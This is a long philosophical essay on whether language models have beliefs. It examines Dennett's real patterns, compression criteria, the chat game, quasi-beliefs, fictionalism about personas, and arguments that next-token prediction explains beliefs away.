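This means that P is simpler than Q, and that someone who already has P gains nothing by adding Q. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one data set for which it is not dispensable. A₁ makes Q dispensable, but the full string A does not make A₁ dispensable, because A is longer.

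A pattern can be real without reproducing the whole data set. Biologists study CpG islands, stretches of DNA where C is followed by G unusually often, even though knowing where they are doesn't reveal the rest of the genome. A belief attribution that predicts the gist of an answer but not its wording is similarly partial.

### What a better rival does to a pattern

A pattern can be real by Dennett's test but not by Suñé and Martínez's stricter definition. Imagine a wider version of frame D, with ten rows of 9,000 dots and the same 1% noise. One person sends the bar-code rule and the exceptions. Another, who hasn't noticed the rule, sends a list of the usual colour of each of the 9,000 columns, and the exceptions. The second message takes about 16,300 bits, against 90,000 for the bit map, so by Dennett's test the column list describes a real pattern. By the stricter definition the list is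 dispensable for this frame, because the bar-code rule is much shorter and anyone who has it learns nothing from the list.

A rival that is merely more accurate doesn't have this effect. Brown's rule predicts the dots better than Jones's, but it is also more complicated, so it doesn't rule out Jones's pattern.

Likewise, a language model's weights are enough to calculate its token probabilities exactly, but they fill gigabytes, so they can't make a short belief attribution dispensable. The sentence "Gemini continues text as people would have written it before 2025" is more likely to do so. If that sentence were simpler than the attribution, counting background assumptions, and the attributed belief added nothing to its predictions, the belief would be dispensable for the data being predicted. Dennett could still call the belief real. Suñé and Martínez could call it real only if it were indispensable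 for some other data, such as the dates that Gemini enters in a calendar.

They admit that someone can rig the result by choosing the data. Anyone can make a random string count as a real pattern by writing it down twice and calling the two copies a data set. They therefore accept only data from actual research, though they don't say exactly what qualifies. Prompts chosen because a belief attribution fits them would be poor evidence for the belief. They also leave open whether a pattern must be non-redundant to be real, or whether compressing the data is enough.

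### Fluids, atoms and human beliefs

Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, judges patterns by the theories that use them. Under what he calls Dennett's Criterion, a higher-level object is a pattern, and it is real if theories that include it explain and predict well. His example is a small sealed box of fluid, such as water. The box holds about 10²⁴ atoms, and describing them fully takes 6 × 10²⁴ numbers, three for each atom's position and three for its velocity. Fluid dynamics needs only a few smooth functions for quantities such as density and temperature, and physicists can derive its equations from the behaviour of the atoms. There is plainly water in the box, even though the atomic description doesn't mention a fluid.

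Wallace rejects the view that "fluid" is only a convenient way of talking about atoms. He argues that the same reasoning would make atoms only a convenient way of talking about subatomic particles, and those only a way of talking about quantum fields. Even the best theory of the fields is an approximation to something unknown, so scientists and everything science has ever confirmed would be useful fictions. He answers "a clear YES" to the question of whether people have beliefs.

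This is a strong reply to anyone who calls beliefs fictions just because they are high-level patterns. It is weaker as evidence that beliefs are real, since nobody has derived the intentional stance from neuroscience the way physicists have derived fluid dynamics from atoms. Wallace says he is throwing caution to the wind when he applies his account so far outside physics. Some readers may also find the criterion too generous. Ladyman recounts in *Patterns All The Way Up* that Wallace had earlier applied Dennett's idea to the many worlds of Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics.

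Wallace adds that we should be able to understand the mechanisms that make the intentional stance work, and why it can fail after brain damage or LSD. By this standard, to count a language model's beliefs as real, we would need a reliable theory of its behaviour that uses them and some explanation of why the network behaves as the theory predicts. The network wouldn't need to contain a separate item for each belief.

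### Success without real beliefs

Krzysztof Posłajko denies that predictive success makes even human beliefs real. In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), he rejects an argument that Komorowska-Mach sets out in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*. The argument is that everyday psychology, which posits beliefs, is extremely good at prediction, and that whatever an extremely successful theory posits is real. Posłajko replies that understanding people is a craft, and that skill in a craft doesn't show that a theory about it is true. He also argues that people ordinarily think of beliefs as concrete causes of behaviour, and that this idea doesn't match reality. He would still keep everyday psychology.

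Komorowska-Mach shares his anti-realism but doubts that ordinary people think of beliefs this way. Infants track other people's goals before they can talk, and some communities manage well without words for "belief" or "desire". In her view, saying what someone believes condenses a nonverbal understanding of that person's whole situation into a single clause. She compares this to saying that branches are breaking because it is windy, which can be true even though no object called windiness exists. Likewise, she says, talk of a language model's beliefs follows stable regularities without implying that the network contains separate belief items.

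Dennett could accept the comparison with wind, since he never claimed that beliefs were separate items in the head. To that extent the dispute is about what the word "belief" implies. The point about craft is harder for him to answer, because he inferred from our success in predicting one another that people's behaviour contains the pattern. If we make those predictions mostly through a wordless skill, particular belief attributions may contribute little to that success.

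The same could be true of someone who predicts a chatbot well after months of using it. An experimenter could test whether an attributed belief contributes to the predictions by writing it down, giving it to people who have never used the chatbot, and seeing whether their predictions improve.

### The cost of interpretation

According to the Santa Fe Institute, Tyler Millhouse argues in *Really Real Patterns* (2021) that the more complex the interpretation needed to read a pattern into a physical system, the less likely the pattern is to be real. An interpretation here is a mapping from the states of the system to the states that the pattern describes. The system instantiates the pattern well if a short program can compute a mapping that is faithful to both.

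One short key is enough to read the moves of a working chess computer in the Game of Life, whichever game it plays. An observer could also "find" a chess game in random debris by adding an entry to the key for each move, but then the game would come entirely from the key.

Millhouse's criterion is stricter than Dennett's because it applies to a machine's states rather than its answers. Two machines can give the same answers in different ways, so a description that compresses their answers equally well doesn't show that both contain the states it mentions. For a language model, the criterion requires a short, fixed method of reading beliefs from the network's states that works across many topics. Special exceptions, such as "it believes this but is playing along", make the method longer and count against the belief. A very flexible method might itself supply the pattern, as the key does with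 the debris.

### Where the patterns are

A recent exchange about grammar raises the question of where to look for a model's beliefs. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) used Dennett's idea of real patterns to argue that the structures linguists describe, such as grammatical subjects, can be real without a dedicated circuit in a brain or a neural network. In a commentary published with the article in 2026, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman asked whether these patterns are in linguistic outputs or in cognition. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt nonetheless call language models good scientific models of certain aspects of human language.

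Nefdt and Ladyman also thought the comparison with the Game of Life was backwards. The game has a simple underlying rule, and complexity appears at higher levels, whereas Futrell and Mahowald had put tidy grammar on top of a messy network. If language is like the game, formal grammar might be the underlying rule rather than the emergent pattern. Nefdt and Ladyman conceded that formal linguistics, unlike physics, doesn't always make successful predictions.

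Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, replied that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so each belief probably doesn't correspond to a single thing in the head. The concept of belief still helps predict behaviour, even though the underlying mechanism is complicated.

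That answers the objection about direction well, since a description can compress data whether the process that produced them was simple or messy. But it doesn't settle where the patterns are. A model's apparent belief could be a pattern in its transcripts, in the activity of its network, or in the human writing it learned from. Finding it in one of these doesn't establish that it is in the others, and a representationalist needs to find it in the network.

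## Real beliefs, quasi-beliefs or useful fictions: the positions on language models

Most philosophers who argue about whether language models have beliefs agree that attributing beliefs to them often predicts what they will do. Realists conclude that the beliefs exist, fictionalists conclude only that talking about beliefs is useful, and others set aside whether the beliefs exist. Philosophers also disagree about whether the beliefs would belong to the network, the persona it presents or a single conversation.

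### Balzac's wedding and the chat game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, tried the intentional stance on ChatGPT 3.5 by asking it about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. ChatGPT said that Balzac married Ewelina Hańska in Berdychiv, Ukraine, that he was not in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that the town had emotional significance for him. Frankish then asked where Sally should go if Balzac is her favourite author and she wants to see the town where her favourite author married. ChatGPT said she should go to Berdychiv.

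Frankish thinks you could have predicted these answers only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. The physical stance is hopeless for a network with billions of parameters. From the design stance, you could predict that ChatGPT would reply appropriately, but not what it would say. Similarly, he says, you would expect a chatbot trained on a language you don't understand to give suitable replies, without knowing their content.

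The test is weaker than it looks. As Frankish explains, the chat software feeds the whole conversation back to the network with each new question. Once "Berdychiv" was in the conversation, anyone could have predicted the later answers by assuming ChatGPT would stay consistent with its own text. In another trial, it said that Balzac married in Paris. But staying consistent with the Berdychiv answer takes some grasp of weddings, such as that the bride and groom are usually in the same place, so the assumption is already close to treating that answer as something ChatGPT accepts. A harder test would put each question in a new conversation, with no earlier answer to build on.

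Beliefs alone don't explain actions, so Frankish also has to attribute a desire to language models. Dennett's method is to attribute the desires a system ought to have, given its needs, and Frankish can't see what need a chatbot would meet by informing or comforting anyone. A chess computer has no needs either, but we can predict its moves by supposing that it wants to play chess. Frankish therefore attributes one basic desire to language models, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must reply cooperatively, by the standards of human conversation, which means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for a session, for instance by requiring replies in verse.

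On this reading, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it wanted to play the game and believed this was a good move, not because it wanted to inform Frankish of anything. In his view, language models have millions of beliefs but only one goal, which makes them "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt".

Frankish objects to describing language models as playing a game of predicting the next word. A forecaster would then have to attribute detailed beliefs about word sequences in each context, which he thinks would be no easier than working from the design stance. He also considers whether the beliefs might be about sentences, so that ChatGPT believes only that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" counts as a truthful move. He suspects that attributing this belief would predict exactly the same answers as attributing the belief that Balzac was married there. If so, he would regard the two attributions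 as different notations for one pattern.

Attributing a single desire, to play the chat game, is harder to defend for models that do more than chat. Frankish admits that we could interpret people as playing the chat game if we had only their words to go on. We attribute more desires to them because their words fit with the rest of what they do. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) mentions a case in which Claude seemed to want to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. A desire to play the chat game doesn't predict who will get an email. By Frankish's own reasoning, we may have to attribute more desires to a model that acts in the world, although he could still object that it has no needs for them to serve.

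### Beliefs and tectonic plates

Frankish chose a generous theory of belief partly to give language models the benefit of the doubt. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a similar theory, which they call objective interpretationism, as the correct account of belief. Goldstein explains it by comparison with geology in a comment on a post by the blogger pauldfr. Whether tectonic plates exist depends on whether the best geological theory includes them, and it includes them if and only if they help explain what geologists observe. In psychology, he suggests, the data are behaviour, so a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the best theory of its behaviour includes them. That theory doesn't have to mention structured representations inside the system. Goldstein thinks we have no more reason to say that beliefs exist only "as if" than to say it of tectonic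 plates.

The blogger replied that plates seem to be more than "as if" objects because geologists infer that they exist as units with causal effects. This is a fair worry about the example, since a plate is a slab of rock whose movement geologists can measure by satellite, whereas a belief in Goldstein's sense need not be a separate thing. But Goldstein could use another example, such as an inflation rate, which has no particular location but which few economists would call a fiction.

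Goldstein's test is stricter than Dennett's in one respect, because it depends on how beliefs compare with rival descriptions. In Dennett's betting story, Jones's simple bar-code pattern is real even though Brown has a more accurate rule. Under objective interpretationism, beliefs have to be part of the *best* theory. If text statistics explained everything a model does, and explained it better than beliefs did, the model would have no beliefs, however much money people had made by betting on them. The best theory might still include both beliefs and text statistics, as geology includes both plates and minerals. Goldstein and Levinstein didn't think the behavioural evidence settled whether the beliefs were genuine or an "elaborate metaphor".

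Goldstein also holds that each conversation with a model is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. He thinks much of the talk about personas comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs for the whole model. His view can explain the conflicting answers about Balzac as a disagreement between two agents, one that said Berdychiv and one that said Paris.

It reduces compression, though. If a forecaster needs a new list of beliefs for every conversation, the description grows with the data, and what they learn from one conversation doesn't help them predict the next. Belief attribution compresses the data most when a single belief, stated once, covers thousands of conversations. Goldstein can allow for this, since separate agents may share most of their beliefs, as people who went to the same school do. Researchers can measure how much they share.

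### The Ruthless Queen and the volleyball

Keeling and Street (2026) apply the idea of real patterns directly in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They argue that the characters people talk to, such as ChatGPT's assistant persona, plausibly have minds. In their view, a character emerges in the conversation as the user and the model each predict what the other will do, and isn't inside any network.

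Keeling and Street first describe a case where this kind of argument would prove too much. In a game of Dungeons & Dragons, where players act out invented characters, Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Callum works out Cadenza's next move by considering the Queen's desire for order at court. He couldn't work it out by monitoring Roberta's neurons. Attributing mental states to the Queen helps Callum decide what Cadenza should do, yet Keeling and Street deny that she has a mind.

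Their reason is that the players' own psychology predicts the game just as well. Roberta wants to keep the game going and has beliefs about how the Queen behaves. This explanation needs two minds instead of four, and it also works when the game breaks down. If Roberta makes the Queen do something wildly out of character, Callum may stop playing and complain, which his own desires explain but Cadenza's don't.

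Keeling and Street also compare chatbots with Wilson, the volleyball with a painted face that the stranded hero of *Cast Away* treats as a friend. Wilson does nothing unless something pushes it, so attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power. If the hero, Chuck, and his long-lost brother separately predicted Wilson's behaviour by attributing mental states to it, there would be no reason to expect them to agree. By contrast, two users who wrongly predict that a chatbot will refuse a request get the same correction when it complies. Keeling and Street call this a "publicly verifiable" error signal.

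The remaining possibility is that a chatbot character is like the Queen, and the model has a mind and is playing a part. Keeling and Street reject this partly because a conversation may pass through several models or copies of a model, so there need not be a single performer. They also cite 2026 work by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which describes assistant behaviour as persona selection. On this account, a model learns to produce many characters in pretraining, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. One can then predict a chatbot by asking what the Assistant would do.

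The account leaves open whether something with a mind lies behind the Assistant. Some people picture the model as a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the friendly persona as a mask. According to Keeling and Street, Marks and colleagues discuss early evidence against this. Outside conversations between a user and an assistant, post-trained models behave much like pretrained ones, and may produce formatted data that makes no psychological sense. If a creature with its own goals were wearing the mask, one might expect those goals to show outside such conversations. The evidence is limited because it would not detect a mind that showed itself only in conversation.

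Jonathan Birch objects that only the text of a conversation persists through it. One reply might come from a data centre in Vancouver, the next from Virginia and the next from Texas. Keeling and Street respond that the character's mental states belong to the conversation, so changing the hardware need not interrupt them. Similarly, in the novel *The Princess Bride*, the Dread Pirate Roberts is a series of men who take over the role. If we grant for the sake of argument that Roberts has a mind, its continuity depends on each man carrying on from the last.

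Keeling and Street need more than Dennett's compression test. The Queen's desires pass that test as a real pattern, because they shorten the description of the game. Keeling and Street exclude them because a better description exists, a reason closer to the rule that Suñé and Martínez use to discard dispensable patterns. They then have to show that no description of a chatbot is better than one based on its character's psychology. They compare that description with the physics of the hardware, which is unusable, and with the goal of predicting the next token, which is too vague. They don't consider a stronger alternative, that the chatbot answers as a polite expert would in the text it was trained on.

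The shared error signal also proves less than Keeling and Street need. When the Sherlock Holmes stories were coming out, readers who had guessed wrong about what Holmes would do got the same correction from the next instalment. Holmes therefore passes the test that Wilson fails, even though he is fictional. They can reply that Conan Doyle's mind explains Holmes more simply, just as Roberta's mind explains the Queen. But that reply depends on whether something can write a convincing character without having a mind itself. They consider a case in which neither the model nor the character has a mind, but there the user supplies the character, as Chuck does with Wilson. A model might instead generate a convincing character by itself, though neither has a mind. That possibility hardly makes sense on an interpretationist view, because a character has beliefs if attributing them is indispensable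 for prediction. Keeling and Street leave open whether interpretationism is true and claim only to have made a plausible case.

### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, tries to keep the benefits of interpretationism without its most disputed claim. He says language models are at least quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. To quasi-believe something is to be "behaviorally interpretable" as believing it. Interpretationists would give the same condition for belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new word. Someone who thinks belief requires inner representations can therefore agree that ChatGPT quasi-believes that Balzac married in Berdychiv.

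This is convenient for people with practical questions. If a model is writing a program, its user may need to know whether the model takes the program to be for Windows or Linux, because that affects the code. The user can find this out without a theory of belief. The behaviour also doesn't have to be perfectly consistent. Chalmers thinks current models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs, even if they are too erratic to have any on some subjects.

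Chalmers says that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. By his definition, a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain layout, so anyone who takes quasi-belief to be sufficient for belief must accept that a great many things are believers. Congdon objects that the definition does not address the interesting question. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that mostly turned people's statements into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the people it talked to. Congdon thinks that philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a language model has a quasi-belief or an actual belief.

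The term "quasi-belief" postpones the question of whether models really believe things, at least for anyone who thinks belief takes more than predictable behaviour. They must still explain what else it takes, which Chalmers's term doesn't specify. For Dennett there is nothing to postpone, because he thinks belief takes nothing more. Claims about quasi-beliefs can still be false. For example, "ChatGPT quasi-believes that Balzac married in Berdychiv" is false if ChatGPT says Paris in nine conversations out of ten. The term also doesn't imply that models have *only* quasi-beliefs, which would need a separate argument.

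Congdon raises a more troubling objection, that a model's quasi-beliefs "invert instantly" when someone tells it to act as a villain. He takes this to show that they aren't psychological states, and prefers to say that models "predict" and "steer". Chalmers partly answers this by tying a quasi-agent to a thread of conversation, in which each step inherits the memory of the last. But the instruction may come halfway through a thread. Anyone who still wants to attribute quasi-beliefs then has to say either that a new quasi-agent has appeared or that the old one is pretending.

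These options lead to different predictions. A villain who pretends has to keep track of the truth to avoid it. Asked where Balzac married, such a villain should name anywhere but Berdychiv, the true answer, and should give the true answer once the act ends. A new quasi-agent with different quasi-beliefs might say Berdychiv by accident. Belief attribution may still work in Congdon's example, which shows only that a forecaster must know which role the model is playing.

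### Chatbots as props

Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that the outputs of current chatbots are literally meaningless. On the leading theories of meaning, words have meaning because speakers intend to communicate, follow conventions or stand in the right causal relations to the things they talk about, and Mallory holds that current chatbots do none of this. Yet someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou" has learned something.

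Mallory explains our use of chatbots as a kind of make-believe, following the philosopher Kendall Walton. In a children's game where the floor is lava, the carpet is a prop, and facts about the carpet determine what the players should imagine. Sometimes people play such games to learn about the prop. If you hear that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine Italy as a boot and learn where the town is. Mallory thinks we learn real facts from chatbots in the same way, by imagining that their text is someone's speech.

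Mallory's account of people who talk to machines is kinder than that of Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. This alarmed him, and he concluded that a simple program could cause delusions in normal people. Mallory thinks the secretary was imagining, much as an audience does at a play.

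His fictionalism is mainly about what a chatbot's words mean. He separates this from the question of whether the network contains representations, and notes that a parrot's brain may represent things even if its speech has no content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also argue that literal meaning requires intentions that language models can't plausibly have. If they are right, ChatGPT didn't state a belief about Balzac, but it could still have one, just as a dog can believe there is food in the bowl without being able to say so.

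*Chatting with Bots* (2024) objects that fictionalism fails to recognise the difference between an advanced chatbot and a calculator, since people can also pretend that a calculator is telling them the answer to a sum. Mallory could reply that some props support richer games than others, but this concedes that something about the prop explains why the game works so well. Pretending that Italy is a boot helps people locate its towns because the coastline really has that shape. Similarly, if pretending that ChatGPT has a certain belief lets people predict its answers to new questions, then its behaviour must have a structure that the pretence captures. That structure is a real pattern in Dennett's sense. A fictionalist can accept this and deny only that the pattern is a belief.

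*Fictionalism about Personas*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies this position to personas. It accepts that everyday psychology predicts language models effectively and compares three explanations. Realists hold that the model has the persona's mental states, simulationists that it simulates the persona, and fictionalists that it generates the persona as a fictional character. The paper favours fictionalism about the Assistant. It argues that realists can't explain how training would produce the mental states, that simulationism taken literally raises difficult conceptual questions, and that fictionalism accounts for the same data without either problem.

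The objection to realism works best against representationalists, who have to explain how training put the right states in the network. Interpretationists only have to explain why the model's behaviour fits the beliefs attributed to it, because on their theory that fit is enough for the model to have them. They can answer that training on human writing, and then on ratings of the model's responses, produced the fit. So the paper's argument gives them little reason to change their minds.

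The distinction behind it is still useful. If a novelist writes a character who believes that the Earth is flat, we can use that belief to predict the character's lines, but not to infer what the novelist thinks. The paper advises researchers who study the insides of models to keep properties of the model apart from properties of its characters. Keeling and Street cite Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found internal representations of whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the dialogue. By themselves, these representations don't persistently track how any one participant feels, so a researcher who found one for fear would still need to work out whose fear it represented.

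### Counterfeit people

In "The Problem with Counterfeit People", an essay on language models published in *The Atlantic* in May 2023, Dennett warned that creating counterfeit digital people could destroy civilisation. He thought that people would take the intentional stance towards anything that seemed to talk sensibly, and that even experts could hardly resist. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls the essay alarmist and notes how scathing it is about the AI community, where Dennett had many admirers.

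This is compatible with Dennett's theory of belief, though it may look like a retreat from it, because being a person takes more than having beliefs. Dennett was happy to attribute beliefs to chess computers, which nobody considers people, and Frankish uses Dennett's theory to argue that ChatGPT has millions of beliefs.

The warning does undermine one argument for realism. Keeling and Street say that users gravitate towards psychological explanations of a character "precisely because" these are the most efficient way to predict it. If Dennett is right, users would do so even if the explanations predicted poorly, as Chuck did with a volleyball. The popularity of belief talk about chatbots is therefore poor evidence that it predicts well, and the predictions themselves still need to be checked.

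Much of the confusion about whether Dennett was a fictionalist comes from the word "fiction", which he used himself. In an essay on the self, he called a centre of gravity "a theorist's fiction" with a well-defined role in physics. But in 1987 he distinguished his view from fictionalism, and his *Publications* page at Tufts University lists a 2022 chapter called "Am I a fictionalist?". An engineer who says that a lorry's centre of gravity is two metres above the road is making a literal claim, and the lorry may tip over if the claim is wrong, whereas someone who says that Holmes lived in Baker Street is not making a literal claim about a resident of London. For Dennett, beliefs are fictions only in the way that a centre of gravity is, as abstract objects that one can be right or wrong about.

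### Telling a real pattern from a useful fiction

If a fiction predicted a model's behaviour in every possible situation as well as real beliefs would, we could not tell the two apart by observing that behaviour. The pattern would be real by Dennett's test, and the fictionalist could then object only that belief requires something else, such as inner representations or consciousness. That disagreement is about what belief is, so watching the model for longer wouldn't resolve it.

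Unlike this, most useful fictions work only within limits, and one can look for those limits. Picturing Italy as a boot helps you find Crotone, but it doesn't help you learn what Italy is made of. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, separate good attributions from idle ones by whether they also get counterfactual cases right, meaning what the system would have done if things had been different. The claim that a lectern "wants" to stay where it is fails this test, because the lectern doesn't resist when someone moves it. Experimenters can run many of the counterfactual cases for a language model by changing the prompt and starting again.

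Changing the role a model plays is an especially informative way to test whether a belief belongs to the model or only to a character. An actor playing Hamlet will leave the stage if the theatre catches fire, whatever Hamlet would do, so the audience can see that the actor has beliefs of his own. Suppose a model plays a helpful assistant, a liar and a schoolchild who has never heard of Balzac. If attributing the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv helps to predict all three, including what the liar avoids saying, that belief is a better candidate for one the model itself holds. If it helps only with the assistant, the belief belongs at most to that character. A realist about characters, such as Keeling or Street, could accept either outcome.

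Representationalists will want to look inside the network as well. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, ask whether taking on a persona changes a model's internal representations of truth or only its outputs. A model that plays Charles Darwin in 1882 denies all knowledge of DNA. If its representations of truth stayed the same, Darwin's ignorance would be a good example of a useful fiction, since we could predict the model's answers by assuming it even though the network still represented the facts about DNA as true. But this contrast supports fictionalism about Darwin's ignorance only by suggesting that the model has something like beliefs of its own. The contrast is also harder to draw for the Assistant, because researchers would first have to find out what the model represents as true when it isn't playing anyone.

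## Whether next-token prediction explains beliefs away

Some critics see no need to find out what a model believes when it isn't playing anyone. They think that the way language models work already makes talk of beliefs unnecessary. Their argument has three premises:

1. A language model only predicts the next token.
2. Next-token prediction explains everything the model does.
3. If an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs covers everything a system does, there is no reason to attribute beliefs to it.

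It follows that there is no reason to attribute beliefs to language models. This debunking argument shows that the supposed evidence for the beliefs doesn't support them, not that the beliefs are absent. Similarly, finding a loose shutter removes the reason to suspect that a noise upstairs was a burglar.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a successful debunking argument. Accepting the debunking explanation must mean rejecting the one that mentions beliefs, and the debunking explanation must be the better of the two. Debunkers usually say theirs is better because it is simpler, but simplicity decides the matter only if the two explanations are otherwise equally good.

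The 1960s chatbot ELIZA meets both conditions. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes it as a two-hundred-line program that searches the user's sentence for key words in order of rank. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so someone who types "My father is afraid of everybody" gets a stock reply for "father", such as "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Anyone who has read the program can predict its replies closely, including the foolish ones. They could predict much less by attributing to ELIZA a belief about the user's father. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that interpretationists should deny that ELIZA has beliefs, even if it fooled somebody for an hour. To debunk a language model's beliefs in the same way, critics need a description of the model as useful as ELIZA's program.

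### The training objective

The pretraining objective is the same for every token, so a forecaster can't use it to predict which one the model will produce. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. The fact that both predict tokens doesn't explain why the first can list the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg.

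Next-token prediction also covers many different tasks. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic, and continuing a syllogism about Socrates is logic, so knowing that a network was trained to predict tokens doesn't settle whether it learned to add or to reason. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues discuss the Sally-Anne task, in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and the model must say where Sally will look for it. A model that answers correctly by keeping track of what other people believe should also pass versions with new characters and hiding places. Small changes should make it fail if it has only matched the story to a familiar pattern. The training objective is compatible with both, and Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues say that explanations this general "retrospectively explain everything while predicting nothing".

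Someone who knows the training objective can predict, for instance, that a model will handle common phrases better than rare ones, but only if they also know something about the training text.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also reject the first premise, because a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started to improve it as a toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its function is still to displace water, because its makers don't seem to have altered it for lubrication. Language models are more like Play-Doh, since developers train them further to answer questions and give advice. This is a good objection to the word "only", but it doesn't support attributing beliefs to the models, since a thing can gain a new function without gaining beliefs, as Play-Doh did.

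### The network's own computation

Anyone with a model's weights can run the network and get the exact probability of every token. In this sense the first two premises are true, but getting exact probabilities takes a lot of computation. A network typically performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a 300-token answer from a model that uses 70 billion weights takes about 42 trillion operations. This gives the probabilities for only one wording. To find out how often the model will give Berdychiv as the place where Balzac married, a forecaster would have to run it many times and sort the answers by meaning.

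The model's computation is the counterpart of Dennett's bit map because it leaves nothing out, but the comparison is imperfect. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes, far more than the text of a few thousand conversations, so they don't compress a record of that size. But they would be much shorter than a list of the model's answers to every possible prompt. Even so, having the weights doesn't make a belief attribution false, just as the Martian's physics doesn't make the stockbroker's order unreal.

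Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, uses the term "architectural redundancy argument" for the claim that a complete description of the algorithm makes mental description unnecessary. He replies by drawing on the vision scientist David Marr, who described information-processing systems at three levels: what the system is for, what procedure it follows and what physically carries it out. For example, the human sense of temperature is for detecting whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold. The procedure compares the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells, and nerves from the skin to the brain carry it out. These descriptions don't compete, and none of them gives us a reason to deny that people feel cold.

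The redundancy argument would also debunk human beliefs, since neurons produce everything people do. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues say that a debunker must either accept this or explain why the two kinds of explanation compete in language models but not in people. Churchland would accept that people have no beliefs, but few critics of language models would want to. A critic who always prefers the lower-level explanation also can't stop at tokens. The network operates on lists of numbers, so by the same reasoning it is "just" a number cruncher and doesn't predict words at all. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber say that nobody is tempted by this conclusion.

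These replies remove an objection to the claim that language models have beliefs, but they don't provide evidence that the claim is true. A dishwasher has a purpose, a procedure and physical parts too, and it has no beliefs. Shevlin also accepts that facts about mechanism can rule out some mental states. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet they do well on puzzles about rotated objects. We say they solve the puzzles without imagery, because using imagery means solving them in a particular way. Shevlin thinks our everyday concept of belief is less tied to mechanism than our concept of imagery is, though Fodor would have disagreed.

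### Asking for the likeliest continuation

Text statistics are the only remaining candidate for a compact rival. Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives the best-known description of this kind. Suppose a model is given "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and responds "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan says that, in an important sense, we have asked which words are most likely to follow that sequence, given the distribution of words in the vast public body of English text, rather than who walked on the Moon. The model does the same thing when it completes a sentence about a novel, "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", with "the Shire", or a rhyme, "Twinkle twinkle", with "little star".

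Shanahan warns against confusing knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If the two were the same, knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would be knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense. The example shows that a system can continue text correctly without knowing a corresponding fact, but it doesn't rule out that such a system knows some facts, since people who can recite the rhyme also know some geography.

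The redescription predicts well for the Moon landing, because people have written that sentence many times. But most prompts of any length are new. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of twenty words, and a training text of ten trillion words contains at most about 10¹³ of them. For a sequence that nobody has written, there are no counts of what came next, so the most likely continuation depends on how one extends the statistics to new cases. Shanahan acknowledges that a language model doesn't cut and paste fragments, and he calls the distribution it models "unimaginably complex", so appealing to that distribution doesn't help a forecaster who wants a short description.

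A forecaster can predict a language model's output by assuming that the model continues a text as people would have. This rule is short and often accurate. But to apply it to a new question, the forecaster has to work out what a person would have written, usually by considering what that person would believe and want. The forecaster is therefore still taking the intentional stance, but toward imaginary writers instead of the model.

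The two descriptions can still lead to different predictions. In an old riddle, a car crash kills a father and injures his son, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues report that language models have given this answer even when told that the mother had died in the crash. Someone who thought the model believed the mother was dead would have predicted a different answer, while someone who knew how often the original riddle appears in print might have predicted the mistake. But people make similar mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that it was Noah's. Whether such errors show that a system has no beliefs depends on how common they are, and a few are not enough.

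Post-training complicates Shanahan's redescription. He imagines a divisive politician called Boris Frump, about whom a raw model might produce high praise or a crude insult. After training on human ratings, it might produce "a well-known politician" instead. Shanahan says the question is now which words "that users and raters would most approve of" are most likely to follow. A forecaster who uses this version has to predict what raters would approve of, and so relies on their psychology as well as on text. Shanahan also suggests treating the trained model as a raw model whose training text included many extra examples by raters and users. But nobody has written those examples, so a forecaster can't count the words in them.

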